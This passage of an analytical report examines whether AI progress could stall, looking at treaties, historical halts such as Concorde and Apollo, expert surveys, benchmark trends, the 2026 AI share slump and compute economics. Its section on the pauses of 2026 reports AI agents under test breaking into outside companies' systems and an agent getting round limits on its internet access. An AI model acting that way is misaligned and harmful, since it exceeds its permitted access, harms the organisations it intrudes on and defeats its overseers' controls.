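- **Inspectors would have to find secret projects.** A government that suspected a rival of cheating might decide to build superintelligence first.
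- **Research on better methods would have to stop.** Such research has been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in under nine years, and its makers would no longer need approval.
- **Nobody could find a very different approach that needs little computing.** Scher and colleagues say their agreement would not withstand such a discovery.

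Even a strong treaty would probably not last forever. With a steady 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a century and almost no chance of surviving a thousand years. Because the proposal lets countries keep their chips, a country that left could resume AI development quickly. Scher and colleagues think that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the time needed to resume to a decade or more, but at greater cost.

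They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A ban is easier to keep when few people want what it forbids. The United States prohibited civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. No country fell behind its rivals by obeying the rule, which stood for half a century before President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025.

### Concorde and the Moon landings

People sometimes stop doing things they know how to do. Concorde, an airliner developed by Britain and France, first flew in 1969 and began carrying passengers in January 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, less than half the usual time. Development cost more than £1 billion, several times the 1962 estimate, and the manufacturers built only 20 aircraft, including prototypes. Only British Airways and Air France bought them.

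Concorde carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. Its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land, so few routes suited it. A crash near Paris in July 2000 killed 113 people. Concorde still worked when commercial flights ended in October 2003, but too few passengers would pay for the time it saved.

The American company Boom Supersonic is trying to bring back supersonic passenger travel. Its small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, but the airliner the company is developing has not flown.

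Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between July 1969 and December 1972, when the landings ended. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion, or more than $250 billion in 2020 dollars. In 1966, near the peak of the programme, NASA received more than 4 percent of all federal spending. Apollo's main political purpose was to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, so later landings were worth much less to its sponsors than the first. NASA cancelled the last three planned missions in 1970.

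Nobody has landed on the Moon in almost 54 years. NASA's current programme, Artemis, sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, and the agency plans a landing in 2028. China aims to land people by 2030. NASA's inspector general had projected that the agency would spend $93 billion on Artemis by 2025. Some of the skill used to build Apollo has also been lost. When NASA engineers studied Apollo's main rocket engine in the 2010s, they had to take apart surviving engines, partly because the original builders had made adjustments by hand without recording them.

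In both cases, people stopped even though they had already reached the goal and so knew it was possible. Nobody has built superintelligence, so there is less evidence that it is possible. Customers might also settle for ordinary AI, as most passengers settled for slower aircraft at a fraction of the price.

The comparison with Apollo and Concorde is weaker in other ways. A second Moon landing did little that the first had not, and the time Concorde saved had limited value. A more capable AI system can take on new work, and one that speeds up research could help to pay for its successor. Apollo depended on one government and Concorde on two, while many companies and several governments are developing AI. The rivalry behind Apollo ended when the United States won the race to the Moon, but rivalry in AI could continue for as long as a better system gives an advantage.

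Neither stop has been shown to be permanent. The return to the Moon is under way after half a century, and supersonic airliners may follow. These cases are better evidence that a stop can last for decades without any technical obstacle than that it can be permanent.

### Collapse of civilisation

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could stop AI research. The stop would be permanent if everyone died, but if some people survived, their descendants might rebuild. It took roughly 10,000 years to get from the first farms to the first computers. Survivors would have books and salvaged machines to learn from, but less coal and oil that is easy to extract.

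A smaller disaster could still cause a long delay, because few organisations can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and it relies on thousands of suppliers for parts. Losing that network would set AI back by years even if every research paper survived.

### How many experts say "never"

Researchers seldom ask survey respondents for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is never reached. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 percent in both groups.

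The definition required a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks that need no physical work. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This is closer to human-level AI than to superintelligence. The other 20 percent therefore covers arrival after 2100, systems that are too expensive and disagreement among the panel, as well as "never".

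If AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by the 80 percent chance that it arrives before 2100 gives rough overall chances of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. If AGI has not already arrived, its implied chance of arriving in a given year is between about 2 and 3 percent from 2039 to 2100, and declines only modestly after 2065. The forecasts therefore do not imply that the chance of success will collapse this century, though the average over the last 35 years could hide a fall near the end.

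An older survey asked about superintelligence directly. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported it in MIT Technology Review in 2016. He had asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they thought it would arrive, using Bostrom's definition, and 80 replied:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
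| Never | 25% |

A quarter of respondents chose "never", but this does not mean that experts give it a 25 percent probability. Someone who thought "never" had a 40 percent chance might have chosen "more than 25 years", and someone who chose "never" might not have been certain. More than half of the fellows did not answer, and their views may have differed.

The 2016 and 2026 surveys asked different people different questions, so the figures cannot show whether belief in "never" has declined. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that every group of forecasters it reviewed has moved its dates earlier in recent years, but that none of the forecasts is especially reliable. Forecasters also cannot check their estimates against a past case, because no field has reached superintelligence or proved that it cannot be reached.

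## What a stall would look like from the position of late 2026

In early December 2026 the best AI systems are still improving quickly, but many investors doubt that they will earn back what companies are spending on them. AI shares fell sharply in November, and OpenAI's revenue reportedly stopped growing in the autumn. If the systems also stopped improving now, people might need about a year to be sure, because the main measures of their ability are either noisy or close to their limits.

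### How soon anyone would notice

A single test is a poor way to detect a stall, since scores flatten as they approach 100 percent whatever happens to ability. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's overall ability to its expected score. In a simplified form, the expected score is

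1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *k* × (ability − difficulty)

and *k* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and *k* is 0.2. A model at 150 on the index would score 50 percent, a model at 160 would score 88 percent and a model at 170 would score 98 percent. Going from 150 to 160 adds 38 percentage points, but going from 160 to 170 adds only 10. Anyone watching this test alone would think that progress had nearly stopped.

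The index shows no stall. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this have improved by only 6 points a year. Globaia, a website that charts the index, lists a record score of 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and a score of 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch recalculates the whole scale as it adds models and tests, so these scores are not comparable with those in its older tables.

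A stall would take time to detect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4 for the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a range equal to about half a year of progress at the recent rate. A few months without a new record would therefore be weak evidence of a stall. A year in which no leading company improved much on tests that still had room for higher scores would be stronger evidence.

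Another common measure has reached its limit. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Until METR has harder tasks, its estimates cannot show whether progress among the best models has stalled or accelerated.

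Progress could also stop in one important ability while the index kept rising. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game and reported that AI systems struggle to improve with experience. Someone who thinks superintelligence requires this kind of learning could reasonably see a stall even as the index shows steady gains.

### Revenue and the fall in AI shares

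OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The Journal's unnamed sources mainly blamed a weak response to the company's latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

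Annualised revenue is a projection from current subscriptions and recent usage, so it can differ a lot from what a company earns in a year. Axios put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion in late September. Reuters later put it at $50 billion for that month, which fits the company's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion much better. If the Axios figure was right, annualised revenue has fallen by more than a quarter instead of staying flat.

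Share prices had already dropped by then. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 47.5 percent of its market value between 6 October and 20 November. The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell 17.9 percent. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one of the worst days was 5 November, when the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent after voters in the midterm elections backed limits on data centres.

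By 1 December Nvidia's shares had recovered to about 34 percent below their record, according to Reuters (*Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies*, The Business Times, 2026). Three days later, after the news about OpenAI, they were down another 8.1 percent with an hour of trading left, according to the Associated Press (*Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, Newsday, 2026).

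Several causes of the slump had little to do with what AI systems can do. Investors were also reacting to higher interest rates, a leadership crisis at Nvidia and possible new limits on chip exports. Nvidia raised its revenue forecast during the slump because demand for its chips was strong.

A fall in share prices makes it harder for a company to raise money, though it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has. OpenAI reduced the size and target valuation of its latest funding round. But Anthropic raised $81 billion, by the Journal's count, in the largest public share offering in history, held in the middle of the sell-off. Its shares briefly fell below the offering price, then rose to 45 percent above it. Two months of falling prices are not enough to show that an AI winter has begun.

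### The case that progress will slow

A panel of 12 experts, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, reviewed the state of AI in November for Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel argues that most of the main advances of the past five years came from scaling, or training models with ever more computing power and data. It thinks that new high-quality data is now running short and that computing for the largest models costs too much.

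The data problem follows from how developers train language models. A widely used rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, is to increase the size of the model and the amount of text in equal proportion. The computing required is roughly proportional to their product, so if computing grows fivefold each year, the amount of text must grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. After five years, a developer would need about 56 times as much text as at the start, and people do not write new text fast enough to supply it.

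The panel expects better algorithms, smaller models and more time spent reasoning to drive the next phase. It did not forecast a stall, despite the headline on Constantin's article. The record since 2024 supports the panel's view, because reasoning models improved faster than earlier ones even as developers worried about running out of text. Reasoning models learn partly from problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, so they depend less on new human writing. But this method may also have limits. If its gains ran out and nothing replaced them, progress might slow to roughly the 6 points a year seen in models that don't use it.

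Yoshua Bengio had earlier suggested that machines and people might face the same wall. Around the end of 2025 he told The Guardian that there was a "clear possibility" of an unforeseen difficulty with no quick solution, but he called a stall "a minority scenario" (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). He also warned that a wall could cause a financial crash, because many investors are counting on steady advances.

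A crash could also come first and cause the stall. OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current annualised revenue. Its suppliers are exposed too. Landymore describes a deal in which Nvidia pledged to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's customers spent less, it would buy fewer chips, and Nvidia would have less money to invest in OpenAI. The European Central Bank has warned about such links, according to *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard.

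Physical shortages could slow progress even if money remained plentiful. The AI100 panel found that data centres are straining supplies of energy and fresh water. Opposition is also growing, and American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. If a chip and its cooling together draw 2 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt site can run 500,000 chips. An owner who can't get more power can increase the site's output only by installing more efficient chips.

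Memory chips have been scarce as well. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), the investor David Cahn recalls that large price rises had made some memory makers worth about $1 trillion each by June. He thinks the level of spending on AI infrastructure is unsustainable, but also that AI itself has never been stronger. He writes that in the previous six months it had become useful for designing chips and circuit boards and for battery research. Cahn invests in young AI companies, so he has a reason to be optimistic about their products.

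GPT-6.2 shows how easily people can mistake one company's trouble for a stall in the field. OpenAI's GPT-5 also disappointed many users in August 2025 and revived claims that AI progress was stalling, until Google released Gemini 3 that November. This time, Anthropic set a new record on Epoch's index in the same month that OpenAI's sales were flat.

### Three ways a boom can end

Senator compares the present boom with the one in expert systems and describes three possible endings. In disillusionment, a technology fails to meet inflated expectations, sponsors withdraw and companies shut down their projects. He thinks this happened to expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly as people learn where the technology works, and the technology becomes one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. His example is the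 internet, and he does not rule out the same result for language models. He hopes for realism and considers it the most likely.

The internet also shows that these endings can overlap. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between March 2000 and October 2002, and many internet companies failed, but internet use kept growing. Investors in AI could likewise lose most of their money even if the technology later justified the excitement.

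Investment in AI is far larger than it was in the 1980s. Senator gives estimates of about $1 billion invested in expert systems in 1985, compared with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. That is more than 80 times as much after inflation. Research has also quickly concentrated on one method. At the main American AI conference, the number of papers with "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025. If language models disappointed, a large part of the field would have to change direction at once.

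Customers are the best reason to expect a different outcome. Most companies that tried expert systems never put them into regular use. Senator cites a 2025 finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilot projects were failing, which sounds similar. But OpenAI alone now has annualised revenue of $50 billion, and the Journal reports that Anthropic earns more, whereas the entire AI market had sales of around $400 million in 1990. Customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide. If prices rose, some would leave, but many would probably stay, as Digital Equipment kept XCON because it saved money.

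### What a crash would leave behind

Trained models would survive most easily, because a model is a file that anyone with access to it can copy. Several developers have published the weights of capable models, and those copies would remain even if the developers went bankrupt. A failed company's private models could be sold. Somebody would still have to pay for the computers that run the models, and the information in the models would slowly go out of date. But unlike an expert system, a language model doesn't need a team of specialists to keep thousands of rules consistent.

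Chips would not last as long. Lisp machines lost their value when ordinary workstations could do the same job, but AI chips have no cheap general-purpose substitute for training large models. After a crash, surviving companies and universities could buy the chips at a discount. But most would be obsolete or worn out within about ten years, so a long recovery would depend more on whether chip factories had stayed in business.

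The November sell-off gives some idea of which companies investors expect to survive. 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？*, a Taiwanese news report, found the worst losses among makers of chips and memory and companies that rent out computing power. The memory maker Sandisk lost nearly half its value during the month, and Nebius and CoreWeave, which rent out computing power, lost 45 and 22 percent. Amazon's and Meta's share prices barely changed, and Google's parent company fell 2.4 percent. These three earn most of their money from businesses other than AI, so they could afford to keep doing some AI research through a slump.

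Start-ups are in a weaker position. Cahn explains that when investment fell in 2022, software companies survived by laying off staff. AI start-ups have few employees and spend almost all their money on computing, so cutting that spending would also leave them with less to sell.

The greatest loss might be among researchers. Universities mostly kept their AI staff after 1987. Since then, as Senator points out, the cost of training large models has drawn many researchers into companies. A collapse in corporate funding would therefore harm research more directly than it did in the 1990s. Some of those researchers would return to universities, but they would no longer have the computers to test ideas on the largest models.

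### If spending stopped growing

A simple calculation based on effective compute shows how much a freeze in spending might slow progress. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles.

Suppose the calculation used to train the largest models grows 5 times a year, and better algorithms make each calculation worth 3 times as much. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15 times a year. If budgets stay fixed, developers can still benefit from cheaper chips. With 1.4 times as much calculation per dollar each year and the same progress in algorithms, effective compute grows 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times a year. The time needed to match one year of the former gain is

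log(15) / log(4.2) ≈ 1.9 years

So progress would continue at a little over half its former speed. If the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, it would gain about 7 points a year instead of 14, close to the rate for models without reasoning.

All three inputs are round numbers, and recent events make two of them less certain. Memory shortages have raised the cost of AI hardware, so a dollar may not buy 40 percent more calculation every year. A crash could make memory cheap again.

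Algorithms would probably improve more slowly as well. Researchers have to test new methods on large models, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones, and others show their full benefit only on large ones. With a fixed amount of computing, each large test leaves less for other tests. Companies short of money would also employ fewer researchers. The table shows how much this matters.

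| Yearly gain from chips | Yearly gain from algorithms | Time to match one year of the former gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 3 times | 1.9 years |
| 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.5 times | 3.7 years |
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 years |
| None | 1.5 times | 6.7 years |

The lower rows would count as stalls, but none would be permanent. A crash that also cut budgets by 90 percent would add a one-off delay of about 1.6 years, which is how long developers growing at the rate in the top row would need to get back to where they had been.

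Some slowdown seems likely even without a crash. If computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year and the computation used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 5, spending on those runs has to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. A $1 billion run would be followed by one costing about $45 billion three years later and $580 billion after five. Longer runs can provide some of the growth, but a company can't keep extending them without delaying its next model. Training compute therefore cannot keep growing at this rate for long, even if investors remain confident.

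### The dispute over overhang

Some people oppose a pause in AI development because it could create an overhang of idle chips and untried methods. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that developing powerful AI sooner would probably make the transition slower and safer, because less unused computing power would have accumulated. If developers stopped training for years while chips improved, their next models might be far more capable than their last, with no intermediate models for people to learn from.

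Critics reply that a pause would also reduce the reason to make chips. Whether they are right depends on what stops. Suppose developers train no large models for two years, and algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3. Companies could still keep building data centres at the old rate, or they could freeze their spending.

| After two years without large training runs | Construction continues | Spending freezes |
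|---|---|---|
| Growth in available computing | 25 times | 2 times |
| Growth from algorithms | 2.25 times | 2.25 times |
| Jump in effective compute on resuming | 56 times | 4.4 times |
| Time behind the former trend | 6 months | 17 months |

If construction continues, the pause produces the sudden jump that Altman feared and delays progress by only half a year. If spending freezes, the jump is much smaller and most of the delay remains. But the first case assumes investors would keep paying for computers that nobody was using to train new models. They might, if companies needed the same computers to serve existing customers.

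Catching up would also take longer than the table suggests. Engineers learn to manage very large training runs by first managing slightly smaller ones. A team that had trained nothing large for two years might fail several times before it could use 25 times as much computing power.

A financial crash would be more like the freeze, because companies would cancel new data centres. It would leave some overhang of cheap second-hand chips. But if prices halved, the same budget would buy only twice as much computing, which equals about three months of progress at the former rate.

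### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also slowed down on purpose this year. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused more of its training after an agent got round limits on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

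The companies stopped because they could not control their systems well enough, not because they lacked money, chips or ideas, so these pauses were not stalls in the technical sense. The pauses had little effect on measured progress. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point to Epoch's index, far less than its margin of error. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

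Pauses of this kind could still become long, because a company that promises to resume only when it has adequate safeguards does not know how long they will take to develop. If more capable systems are harder to control, the pauses may grow longer as the systems improve. On a chart, this would look the same as a technical limit, but researchers would know how to go further. A company that ignored the danger could therefore end the slowdown for everyone, unless governments stopped it with something like the international ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

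### When AI does part of the research

In earlier slumps, progress depended entirely on the people who stayed in the field, but that is starting to change. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's measured work on developing models in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set and supervised the tasks. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

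Benaich also describes a small public example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a model, runs a five-minute experiment and keeps the change if the result is better. It can repeat this all night on one graphics processor. Benaich, who invests in AI companies, expects much from such methods but acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without human involvement.

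How much AI would speed a recovery depends on how much of the research still has to wait for people or training runs. Suppose AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If algorithms improved faster by the same proportion during the spending freeze, the gain that used to take one year would take about 1.5 years instead of 1.9. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research could go up to ten times as fast, limited by the remaining tenth. Much of that tenth might be spent waiting for training runs, which extra AI researchers cannot shorten without more chips.

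AI systems that do research would survive a crash better than human researchers in some ways. They would not take other jobs, and a company could start using them again as soon as it could pay for the computing. But running them would use chips that could otherwise serve paying customers or run experiments. In a slump, a company might earn more by renting out its computers than by using them for research that could take years to pay off.
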